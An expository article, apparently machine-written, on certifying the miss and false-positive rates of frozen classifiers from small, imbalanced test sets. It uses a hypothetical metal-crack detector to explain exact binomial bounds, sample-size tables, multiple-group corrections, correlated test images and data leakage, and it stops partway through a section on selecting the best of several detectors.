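# Certifying the error rates of frozen classifiers trained on small, imbalanced datasets

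## What does it mean to certify the error rate of a frozen classifier?

A binary classifier takes an input, such as a photograph of a metal part, and labels it positive ("crack") or negative ("no crack"). Engineers build classifiers to find cracks in machine parts, obstacles on railway tracks and tumours in scans, where a wrong "negative" can get somebody hurt. Certifying a classifier's error rate means using labelled data (cases whose true class is known) to show, with a stated level of confidence, that it is wrong on no more than a tolerable share of the cases it will be used on. Much of the statistics is old; Clopper and Pearson published the standard confidence limits for a proportion in 1934. The difficulty is that dangerous cases are usually rare, so the maker of a detector may have thousands of harmless examples and only a few dozen dangerous ones.

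### Two kinds of error, and why accuracy hides one of them

Most trained classifiers first compute a score, a number that should be higher the more an input looks like a positive, and return "positive" when the score reaches a threshold. The same trained network therefore gives a different classifier for each threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more of the cracks but also raises more false alarms.

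Comparing the classifier's answers with the true classes gives four counts, which make up the confusion table: true positives (TP, cracks found), false negatives (FN, cracks missed), true negatives (TN, sound parts passed) and false positives (FP, sound parts flagged as cracked). Four quantities follow from these counts.

- The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the probability that the classifier returns "negative" when the true class is positive. The counts give an estimate of it, FN / (TP + FN).
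- The false-positive rate is the probability that the classifier returns "positive" when the true class is negative, with the estimate FP / (FP + TN).
- Prevalence is the share of positive cases among all cases met in use.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right, TP / (TP + FP).

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide when positives are rare. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2011), in *SMOTE*, gave the example of mammograms in which 98% of the pixels are normal and 2% abnormal. A rule that always guesses "normal" is 98% accurate there and finds nothing. The same arithmetic for 1,000 metal parts, 20 of them cracked, looks like this:

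| | Always "no crack" | A working detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks found (TP) | 0 | 18 |
| Cracks missed (FN) | 20 | 2 |
| Sound parts passed (TN) | 980 | 940 |
| False alarms (FP) | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 95.8% |
| Miss rate | 100% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 4.1% |
| Precision | undefined | 31% |

The working detector has the lower accuracy and is the only one of the two worth installing.

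Precision and accuracy both depend on prevalence, even when the classifier stays the same. If the working detector kept its error rates but only 2 in 1,000 parts were cracked, about 4% of its alarms would be real. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates the effect on accuracy with a hypothetical classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, 86% with those numbers reversed, and 90.7% at the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about 3 to 4. The rates for cats and for dogs are the same in all three cases, which is a good reason to certify the miss rate and the false-positive rate separately.

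Those rates stay constant only while the mix of inputs within each class stays constant. A detector that finds wide cracks more easily than hairline cracks will have a higher miss rate in a factory where most cracks are hairline. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) give the example of a kitchen knife, whose probability of failing to cut a vegetable would probably differ between a private household in Europe and a commercial kitchen. An error rate is therefore defined for a classifier and a distribution together. For safety, the relevant distribution is the deployment distribution, which gives the probabilities with which inputs and true classes occur where the classifier is used.

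### Why the classifier has to be frozen

A frozen classifier is a trained model whose parameters, preprocessing and decision threshold are fixed before testing and do not change in use. Write $f$ for the classifier and $P$ for the deployment distribution. The miss rate is then

$$\beta = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big(f(x)=\text{negative} \,\big|\, y=\text{positive}\big).$$

Nobody knows $\beta$, but it is one definite number. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, treats each test of a fixed classifier as the flip of a biased coin, with the true error rate as the bias. For the miss rate, $n$ independently drawn cracked parts amount to $n$ flips, and the number of misses $K$ follows the binomial distribution:

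$$\Pr(K=k) = \binom{n}{k}\,\beta^k(1-\beta)^{n-k}.$$

This formula does not include the network's size or training method. Testing a classifier therefore means estimating a proportion, whether it is a model with a hundred million weights or a rule of thumb with one, much as an inspector samples bolts from a shipment to estimate the share that are defective.

Retraining the network, moving the threshold or changing how the software crops the images produces a different function with its own $\beta$. The old counts describe only the previous function, not the new one or the training method in general. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) separates uncertainty about the performance of one trained model from uncertainty about a learning procedure, where the training data, random seed and settings also vary. The lecture note *Machine Learning*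 (2025) states that when the parameters are held fixed, the only randomness left comes from the choice of test set.

A certificate is more useful if outsiders can check which model was tested. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of risk control in image classification, records cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of the model file and its configuration for this purpose.

### Training, calibration and test data

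A developer needs three sets of labelled data. The developer fits the model's parameters on the training set, sets the decision threshold on a calibration set not used in training, and measures error once on the test set, after freezing the classifier.

Langford's one procedural requirement is that the learner commit to a classifier without knowledge of the test examples. On Nessler and colleagues' strict reading, no information about the test examples may reach the training process, even through what the engineers know, and the test examples should be sampled after training. This rules out the common practice of looking at test results, adjusting something and testing again. It is also hard to prove afterwards that a team followed the rule. The protocol in *ShiftGuard* reserves the test data until the classifier and the certificates are frozen, but the paper acknowledges that its archive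 cannot independently establish every aspect of the order of execution.

The binomial formula also requires the test cases to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every case is drawn from the same distribution and no draw influences another. For a claim about the error rate in use, that distribution must be the deployment distribution. Langford calls independent drawing from the distribution the only unverifiable assumption in the theory, and all the results depend on it. Langford's own example, forecasting rain, satisfies it only roughly, and only for days that are well apart. With metal parts, the danger is counting ten photographs of one crack as ten independent draws. A detector that misses the crack in one photograph will probably miss it in the others.

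### From a point estimate to an upper bound

Suppose a detector misses none of 60 cracked parts drawn independently from those it encounters in use. The point estimate of its miss rate, the observed share of misses, is 0%. But a detector with a true miss rate of 3% would also miss none of 60 such parts about one time in six ($0.97^{60} \approx 0.16$), so this result cannot rule that rate out. An upper confidence bound accounts for such luck. It is computed from test data so that it is at or above the true error rate in at least a stated share of repeated samples, often 95%. For a frozen classifier, the usual choice is the exact binomial bound, which is the largest error rate that could plausibly have produced the observed number of errors.

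The gap between the two figures can be large. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026), a paper on privacy guarantees for images, reports a test of frozen classifiers on unseen face data. Eleven of 20 made no errors, but with only 9 or 10 test samples per class, the upper bound on their error rates was still at least 0.52. The bound is that high partly because the study covered 80 error rates at once and used about 99.94% confidence for each, but ten samples would not support a low bound at 95% either.

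In *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, Gorriz (2026) argues that observed accuracy should be replaced by an upper bound on the true risk, because accuracy is an average that carries no measure of its own uncertainty. More than half of the papers at MICCAI 2023, a medical-imaging conference, gave no uncertainty for their performance figures, according to *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025). Among the classification papers that did report uncertainty, only 12% gave confidence intervals.

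The 95% describes the procedure. If a laboratory repeatedly drew fresh test sets and computed a bound from each, at least 95% of the bounds would lie at or above the true error rate. Any one bound either holds or doesn't. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, lists as a fallacy the belief that a given 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, and adds that even the long-run figure depends on all the assumptions being correct. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found that a 1999 study meant to detect this misreading had itself marked a version of it as the right answer. Calculating a probability for one particular bound requires a Bayesian method with a prior distribution, which is an assumption about which error rates were plausible before the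 test.

The share of issued certificates that are true can be far below 95%, even when the issuer relies on 95% bounds. Suppose a hundred makers submit detectors whose error rates all exceed the tolerable rate, and the issuer passes those whose 95% upper bound falls below that rate. On average, no more than five will pass, but all of those certificates will be false.

### The parts of a certificate

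A certificate, in the sense used from here on, is a statement with six parts:

1. the component, meaning one frozen classifier with its preprocessing and threshold;
2. the error rate in question, such as the miss rate;
3. the distribution for which the statement holds;
4. the bound;
5. the confidence level;
6. the assumptions, above all about how the test cases came to be in the sample.

A hypothetical certificate might read, "With 95% confidence, version 4.1 of the detector misses fewer than 10% of the cracked alloy A parts that leave a certain production line, provided that the test parts are an independent random sample of those parts." If any of the six elements is missing, the statement becomes either vague or impossible to check.

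The bound has to come from outside the statistics. Nessler and colleagues analyse the risks of the intended use to set a minimum performance requirement, which the test must then confirm. The distribution is harder to specify. Engineers commonly write an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the system is allowed to operate, but this does not include how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock would attach a probability to every class of situation in the description. Nessler and colleagues doubt that anyone can write down a formula for all the inputs of a realistic application, and ask instead for a description of how to collect a random case. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) adopts this approach for the audits of TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and inspection company, so that a third party could repeat the sampling. It uses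 "certificate" more broadly, for a statement that a system meets a catalogue of requirements, with the statistical claim at its core and others that include secure software development and data privacy.

Machine-learning researchers also issue robustness certificates, which certify a different property from error rates. A classifier is robust around an input if its output stays the same for every input within a small distance. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, define this property without reference to the true class, and note that requiring it at every possible input would force a classifier to give one constant answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, give the example of a classifier that outputs "dogs" for every picture, which is perfectly robust but unreliable.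 Similarly, a crack detector that always returns "no crack" would be certified as perfectly robust despite a miss rate of 100%. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) combines robustness with correctness by counting the test examples on which the prediction is both unchanged within a given radius and correct. Checking correctness requires labelled data, and extending the resulting share to future inputs takes the same sampling assumptions as any other error rate.

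### The crack detector

A hypothetical case will serve as the running example. A manufacturer trains a crack detector for metal parts on 4,000 images, of which 80 show cracks, and then freezes it. Held out from training are 60 further crack images, each of a different part. The parts come in three alloys, and the held-out images do not match the cracked parts that the detector will meet in use:

| Alloy | Held-out crack images | Share of held-out crack images | Share of cracked parts in use |
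|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 83% | 60% |
| B | 10 | 17% | 30% |
| C | 0 | 0% | 10% |

These 60 images are the only fresh evidence about the miss rate. Photographs of sound parts are cheap, and the manufacturer could test on another 100,000 of them, but they bear on the false-positive rate alone. If $\beta_A$, $\beta_B$ and $\beta_C$ stand for the miss rates on the three alloys, the miss rate in use is

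$$\beta = 0.6\,\beta_A + 0.3\,\beta_B + 0.1\,\beta_C.$$

There are 50 images for estimating $\beta_A$, 10 for $\beta_B$, and none for $\beta_C$, which accounts for one cracked part in ten.

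## How many labelled examples does an error bound take?

An upper bound on the miss rate depends on how many positive examples the developer tested, how many the classifier missed, and the confidence level. Clopper and Pearson's method (*The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, 1934) gives a 95% bound of 4.9% if the crack detector misses none of its 60 held-out cracked parts, and 7.7% if it misses one. Both figures assume independent draws and apply to the alloy mix of the held-out images, not to the mix in use.

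### Inverting the binomial test

Suppose the detector missed one part in 60. To judge whether its true miss rate could be 10%, the manufacturer works out how often a detector that bad would do this well. At a miss rate of $p$, the probability of $k$ or fewer misses among $n$ cracked parts is

$$F(k;n,p)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}.$$

For one miss in 60 and $p=0.10$ this comes to 1.4%, so a true rate of 10% is hard to believe. For $p=0.05$ it comes to 19%, and 5% remains quite plausible. The upper bound $U$ is the rate at which the probability equals 5%:

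$$F(k;n,U)=0.05.$$

Only one rate satisfies this equation, because $F$ falls steadily as $p$ rises. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Available Guardrails* by differentiating the sum. All the terms cancel except one, which is negative. If the detector misses every part, the bound is 1. Software can compute $U$ directly as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$.

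This bound holds in at least 95% of samples. To see why, let $\beta$ be the true miss rate, and let $c$ be the largest number of misses for which $F(c;n,\beta)$ is below 5%. Because $F$ falls as the rate rises, the bound is below $\beta$ exactly when the detector makes $c$ misses or fewer. This happens with probability $F(c;n,\beta)$, which is below 5% by the choice of $c$. If no such $c$ exists, the bound is never below $\beta$. Statisticians call the bound exact because this argument uses no approximation and works for every sample size and true rate.

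An "exact" 95% bound holds in at least 95% of samples, and usually in more, because misses come in whole numbers. With 60 parts, the lowest possible bound is 4.9%, so the bound always holds for a detector whose true miss rate is 3%.

A certificate only needs an upper limit, so the whole 5% chance of being wrong can be assigned to that limit. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% between its two ends, and its upper end for no misses in 60 would be 6.0%.

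### No misses, and the rule of three

With no misses, only one term of the sum is left, and the equation can be solved by hand:

$$(1-U)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad U=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-U)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. For small $U$, $\ln(1-U)$ is close to $-U$, so $U\approx 3/n$. This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided that $n$ is above 30. For 60 parts it gives 5.0% against the exact 4.9%. For 10 parts it gives 30% against 25.9%, which is less accurate but too high, so it is still a valid upper bound.

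Turned round, the formula gives the number of positives needed to certify a limit $\varepsilon$ with no misses, $n\ge\ln 0.05/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. The same can be done numerically when the test includes a miss or two. The smallest numbers of positives that bring the 95% bound down to the limit are:

| Limit on the miss rate | No misses | 1 miss | 2 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
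| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Certifying a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many positive examples. The manufacturer's 60 crack images can support a limit of 5% on the miss rate if the detector misses none of them, and a limit of 10% if it misses one. With two misses, the bound is 10.1%, just above the 10% limit. Even with no misses, 60 images are too few to support a limit of 1%.

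The manufacturer has to choose the number of test parts before testing starts. It cannot keep adding parts after seeing a miss at part 50 until the bound looks better. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the zero-error formula to false alarms from a detector of machine-written text, fixes both the detector and the sample size before anyone sees a result. Stopping rules that depend on the results need a different, sequential method.

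### Why the normal approximation fails at small counts

The interval in most introductory textbooks, called the Wald interval, replaces the binomial distribution with a normal one. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is

$$\hat p+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share of misses. If there are no misses, both terms are zero, and so is the "upper limit". A manufacturer who used this formula could declare the detector perfect after 60 parts, or after three.

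For one miss in 60, the formula gives a bound of 4.4%, which is lower than the exact bound for no misses. A detector with a true miss rate of 4.4% would miss at most one of 60 parts about a quarter of the time. The formula estimates its margin of error from the same few misses as the rate, so a lucky sample produces both a low estimate and a narrow margin.

More data do not steadily make the Wald interval more reliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the two-sided 95% Wald interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. The share climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592, because the interval computed from a single error now ends just below 0.5% and every sample with one error therefore misses the true rate. Brown and colleagues attribute the poor coverage to the discreteness and skewness of the binomial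 distribution, and note that for one-sided limits, the kind a certificate uses, skewness can do the greater damage.

They also collected the warnings that 11 popular textbooks attach to the formula. One common condition is that $np$ and $n(1-p)$ should be at least 5. Nobody can check this condition, because $p$ is the unknown rate, and meeting it does not guarantee good coverage. With 40 trials and a true rate of 50%, both products equal 20, yet the interval contains the true rate only 91.9% of the time.

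Recent simulations with classifier metrics gave similar results. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that with fewer than 50 examples and a high success rate, the Wald interval's coverage (the share of samples in which it contained the true value) was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or lower. Even with 100 examples, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage of 92.5%, averaged over true success rates between 0 and 1.

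There is less agreement on what should replace it. Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide and recommend either the Wilson interval, a more reliable approximation, or a Bayesian interval. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues favour the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian with a standard prior. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also gives Wilson and Jeffreys the best scores for coverage and width combined.

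The Wilson limit is a good choice for estimating a rate, but a certificate's bound must hold at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rate. With no misses in 60 cracked parts, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is 4.3%. A detector with a true miss rate of 4.4% has a 6.7% chance of missing none of the 60, so its Wilson limit would be wrong more often than the 5% allowed. The Wilson limit also saves few examples. Certifying a miss rate of at most 1% with no misses would take 268 positives, compared with 299 for the exact bound. The exact bound is the better choice when somebody will rely on the number for safety.

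### Only positives count, but they can be over-represented

The $n$ in all these formulas is the number of positives. If the manufacturer adds its 100,000 photographs of sound parts and gets no false alarms, the bound on the false-positive rate is 0.003%, but the bound on the miss rate does not change.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), which studies classifiers that may decline to answer, therefore sets a minimum sample size for each class separately. The minimum has the same form as the zero-miss formula, and extra examples of one class cannot make up for a shortage in the other. Anglin calculates that estimating a recall (one minus the miss rate) of about 90% to within five percentage points, at 90% confidence, takes 99 positives, which means labelling 396 texts if a quarter of them are positive.

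At lower prevalence, a random sample requires far more labelling. If one part in 1,000 is cracked, a random sample from the production line would need about 299,000 parts to yield 299 cracked ones. But a test set does not have to contain cracked and sound parts in their natural proportions. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which bounds the share of attacks that a filter for language models lets through, computes its Clopper-Pearson bound from the malicious examples alone. It assumes that, given the number of examples in each class, the malicious and benign examples are independent draws from their respective distributions.

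For the crack detector, this means that the manufacturer can add as many cracked parts to the test set as it can find, as long as they are a random sample of the cracked parts met in use. The reject bin is a convenient source, but it can break this condition because it holds only parts whose cracks somebody has already noticed. If human inspectors and the detector both overlook hairline cracks, testing on parts from the reject bin will make the detector look better than it is. Cracks made in a laboratory may also be unrepresentative, since they may be cleaner or wider than those that form in use.

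Precision depends on prevalence, so the manufacturer cannot measure it directly on an enriched set and has to calculate it from the two error rates and the prevalence where the classifier will be used.

A useful certificate still requires labelled negatives, because it must bound false alarms as well as misses. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a medical triage classifier whose only acceptance condition was its recall on critical cases. One version passed while labelling almost every merely urgent case as critical. Similarly, a crack detector that flags every part would pass a test of its miss rate.

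### The chance that a good detector passes

A sample of 299 positives is enough to certify a miss rate of at most 1% if the detector misses none of them. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 22% chance of detecting all 299. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true miss rate of about 0.075%, roughly one-thirteenth of the limit.

Priye and colleagues call the probability of obtaining a certificate its availability, and the exact bound makes it easy to calculate. Write $\gamma$ for the permitted chance of a false certificate (5% so far) and $\varepsilon$ for the limit. The bound is at or below the limit exactly when

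$$F(k;n,\varepsilon)\le\gamma.$$

The manufacturer can therefore find the largest passing number of misses, $k^*$, before testing anything. If the true error rate is $r$, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution with that rate, and the availability is

$$\Pr(K\le k^*)=F(k^*;n,r).$$

If even a test with no misses would not pass, the availability is zero. Priye and colleagues checked the formula against simulations in 432 settings and found a mean absolute difference of 0.00067. For the 60 crack images, it gives the following chances of passing:

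| True miss rate | Limit of 10% (at most 1 miss) | Limit of 5% (no misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 74% |
| 1% | 88% | 55% |
| 2% | 66% | 30% |
| 5% | 19% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

A detector with a true miss rate of 5%, half the 10% limit, still fails certification about four times out of five when tested on 29 positives, the number that suffices if it misses none. With so few positives, failing to get a certificate is therefore weak evidence that a detector is unsafe. Priye and colleagues calculate that giving this detector an 80% chance of passing takes 179 positives, about six times as many.

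They study selective predictors, which act on a prediction only when it looks reliable enough, and they certify the error rate among the predictions acted on rather than a miss rate. The arithmetic requires only a fixed number of independent cases and a constant probability of error, so it also applies to a miss rate, where the "examples" are positives.

The manufacturer does not know $r$ when it plans the test. It can guess from calibration data, but the required sample size depends heavily on the gap between the true rate and the limit, so an optimistic guess can leave the test with far too few examples.

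### What separate claims for separate groups cost

A buyer who mostly handles alloy B will want a bound for alloy B. If the detector misses none of the held-out cracks, the separate 95% bounds are 5.8% for alloy A, which has 50 images, and 25.9% for alloy B, which has 10. Alloy C has no images, so its bound is 100%.

Each of these bounds has its own 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false can be higher. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction: to keep the overall chance at $\delta$ for $J$ groups, use a failure level of $\delta/J$ for each. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

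$$\Pr(\text{at least one false bound})\le J\cdot\frac{\delta}{J}=\delta.$$

This holds even if the errors in different groups are related. For alloys A and B together, each has a level of 2.5%, which raises the bounds to 7.1% and 30.8%.

The correction itself is fairly cheap. Priye and colleagues take a limit of 10%, an overall failure level of 5% and an 80% chance of passing for each group, and calculate how many examples each group needs:

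| Number of groups | True error rate | Examples per group | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

Going from one group to 500 means each group needs a little over three times as many labelled examples, because the number needed per group grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The total grows much faster, since every group needs its own examples.

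In the last row of the table, raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% narrows the gap to the limit from five percentage points to one and increases the number of examples needed from 450 to 13,407. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a gap one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many examples, which accounts for most of the increase. Lowering the classifier's error rate by a few points may therefore save far more labelling than any statistical refinement could.

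If each group has an 80% chance of passing, ten of fifty groups will fail on average. With independent samples, the chance that all fifty pass is roughly 1 in 70,000. A manufacturer that needs every group certified has to plan for a much higher chance of passing in each group.

There are two ways to reduce this effect. The first is to divide the 5% unequally, as long as the shares are fixed before the test and add up to no more than 5%. With 1% for alloy A and 4% for alloy B, the bounds become 8.8% and 27.5%. Priye and colleagues found that a suitable division, chosen from planning data, increased the share of predictions they could certify by 0.011 on average. The second way is to merge groups, which pools their examples but also changes the claim. A bound for alloys A and B together can hide a high miss rate on B, and Priye and colleagues advise against merging groups that a user, a regulator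 or a court needs to keep separate.

In their test on images of skin lesions, the procedure could certify all of one frozen classifier's predictions at a precision target of 80% when it treated them as a single group. It could certify only 72% at the same target when it set a separate requirement for each of seven lesion classes.

### Stable estimates and clean test results

For rare events, a model's estimates can stop changing long before the data can support a decision, though developers often take stable estimates as a good sign. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, simulated a medical outcome that affects 2% of patients and fitted risk models to it with four versions of logistic regression. They certified a model only when its confidence bands were narrow enough for the patients who might need referral and settled the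 referral decision for nearly all of them.

The overall size of the fitted coefficients was similar across the four methods after 500 patients, about ten of whom had the outcome, and changed little after that. None of the 1,000 simulated datasets had produced a certified model by 8,000 patients (about 160 events), but over 99% had by 64,000 patients (about 1,283 events).

Foo and Chang found the same gap in real data, a sample of 300,000 US births that included 1,660 infant deaths. A rule based on precision over the whole population was met after 141,345 births, when 56.8% of the profiles that might warrant referral were still undecided. Their stricter rule, which applies only to those profiles, was still not met at 300,000. The model's performance on births from the following year barely changed between 141,345 and 300,000 births. Their confidence bands are deliberately conservative, so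 these results don't show that the minimum is close to 300,000 births.

These models were still learning as patients arrived, and the certificates concerned individual referral decisions, so the numbers do not apply to a frozen crack detector. The reason behind them still applies, because the bound on a miss rate depends only on the cracked parts, much as usable information in Foo and Chang's model grows with the number of events and hardly at all with the number of patients who stay well.

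A test with no failures at all can mislead in a similar way. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, looked at benchmarks that try to provoke harmful outputs from AI models. Kaur assumed a model that produces a harmful output on 0.1% of prompts and calculated how often it would produce none at all during a test. The calculation is $(1-0.001)^n$, with prompts in the role of cracked parts:

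| Benchmark | Prompts | Chance of no harmful outputs | 95% upper bound after none |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 73.1% | 0.95% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 12.2% | 0.14% |

The 0.1% is an assumption. The table also treats prompts as independent, although many are variations on one template. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so its row shows only what a test of that size could do.

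Finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts does little to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A model with the higher rate would produce no harmful outputs 59% of the time, and one with the lower rate 77% of the time. For a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of such a result below 5%, and seven of the eight test suites that Kaur examined are at least that large. Kaur recommends publishing the upper bound on the harm rate alongside the number of failures. For AdvBench, this would mean reporting no harmful outputs in 520 prompts and a harm rate that could still be as high as about 1 in 174.

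## When does a held-out test set give a false bound?

If the crack detector misses none of its 60 held-out cracked parts, the exact formula gives a 95% bound of 4.9%. It gives the same bound if the 60 images show only 30 different parts, if some of them closely resemble training images, if the manufacturer chose this detector because it did well on them, or if an inspector labelled some of them wrongly. The formula uses only the numbers of cases and misses, so the bound doesn't show whether an assumption has failed.

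### Several images of one part

In the running example, every held-out image shows a different part. Suppose instead that the manufacturer photographed 30 cracked parts twice each. Two photographs of one part are not independent draws, so the safe choice is to count parts rather than photographs. A part counts as missed if the detector misses it in either photograph. If none of the 30 parts is missed, the 95% bound on the share of parts missed is 9.5%. The miss rate per photograph cannot exceed that share, so 9.5% bounds it too.

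Counting parts treats the second photograph as worthless, which is usually too harsh. Let $m$ be the number of images per part, and let $r$ now stand for the correlation between the results (miss or no miss) on two images of the same part. The variance of the number of misses on one part is the sum of $m$ variances, each $\beta(1-\beta)$, and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each $r\beta(1-\beta)$. Over $n$ images in total, the observed share of misses $\hat\beta$ therefore has variance

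$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta)=\frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)r\big].$$

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent images that would estimate the miss rate equally precisely. For 60 images without a miss:

| Cracked parts | Images per part | Effective sample size if $r=0.5$ | Approximate bound if $r=0.5$ | Bound from counting parts |
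|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 30 | 2 | 40 | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| 12 | 5 | 20 | 13.9% | 22.1% |
| 6 | 10 | 10.9 | 24% | 39% |

The bounds for $r=0.5$ are rough, because the design effect describes only the variance, while an exact bound depends on the whole distribution. We also can't estimate $r$ from a test without misses, because every result is the same. A certificate should therefore be based on the number of parts.

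Real test sets can be much smaller when counted this way. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) tested fault detectors for rolling bearings on up to 240 segments of vibration signal. The segments came from 24 recordings of 8 bearings, and many got nearly identical scores.

The sample size should be the number of patients, flights or other units that will be new when the classifier is in use. For a tumour detector the unit is usually the patient. For a drone's obstacle detector it is the flight, because thousands of frames from one flight share the same weather, lens and route. If the claim is about new factories, all the cracked parts from a single factory count as one draw, and one draw without a failure gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence.

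### Leakage from the training data

The training and test data should be split by the same unit. If photographs of one part end up on both sides, the detector can recognise the part instead of the crack. This is one form of data leakage, which *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or preprocessed the data.

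Vieira and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake on recordings from Paderborn University. They divided the data in 20 ways, trained a network on each division, and then tested the same trained network on different recordings. Their measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without the fault, so that guessing gives 50%. The ranges cover three ways of presenting the signal to the network:

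| Test recordings | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Bearings absent from training | 54–77% |
| Bearings from training, under new operating conditions | 87–92% |
| Bearings from training, repeat recordings under the same conditions | 98.6–100% |

The network stayed the same, so the whole difference comes from the test data. Vieira and colleagues also examined 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults. None described splitting the data by bearing, and 16 reported results of 98% or better.

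Leakage is common well beyond engineering. Kapoor and Narayanan compiled reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found it in 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analysed 12 papers on predicting civil wars. They found leakage in four, the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. After they corrected it, the advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUROC in the fourth.

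Some of these errors came from preprocessing. One of the four papers filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which leaks information about the test cases into training. Choosing input features on the full dataset causes the same leak, as does oversampling (copying or interpolating rare positives) before the split. Splitting first and fitting every preprocessing step on the training data alone prevents this.

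Splitting by part does not help when an input reveals the label. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted hypertension from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a hypothetical bird-call classifier that learns to recognise audio formats because its training recordings of different species come in different formats. The manufacturer would have this problem if it photographed cracked parts on a laboratory bench and sound parts on the production line. The detector could then score perfectly on new parts by recognising the bench.

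The effect of duplicates on the bound is easy to calculate. Suppose 20 of the 60 test images are near-copies of training images and the detector always gets them right. Only the other 40 images then test the detector, so if it misses none, the bound should be 7.2%. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% would pass a no-miss test 13% of the time instead of 4.6%. The bound can't be corrected this way for a detector that recognises the bench, because all 60 results may be worthless.

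Developers can look for duplicates directly. *VISION Datasets* (2023), a collection of industrial inspection images, groups images by serial number where the file names contain one, and uses a trained similarity model to compare the defects. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) proposes an indirect check in which developers deliberately leak some test images into training. On a clean split of driving images, 10–20% leakage clearly raised the scores, while on a split that already leaked, scores never rose by more than 5%. A detector already close to perfect would also show little increase, so the check can raise a false alarm.

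Another risk is that a network someone else pretrained on web images has already been trained on some of the test images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that the developers of CLIP, a widely used image model, found up to 21.5% of the images in some public test sets in its training data. Model developers have often concluded that such overlap hardly affects their results, and unpublished photographs from a factory are unlikely to be in the pretraining data.

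### Choosing the best of several detectors

Suppose the manufacturer trains 20 detectors, tests them all on the same 60 cracked parts and keeps the best. If each has a true miss rate of 5% and their misses are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one detector misses none of the 60 parts. That detector would get a false bound of 4.9%, below its true miss rate. In practice the chance is lower, since similar detectors tend to miss the same cracks, but it can still be far above the 5% that the certificate allows.

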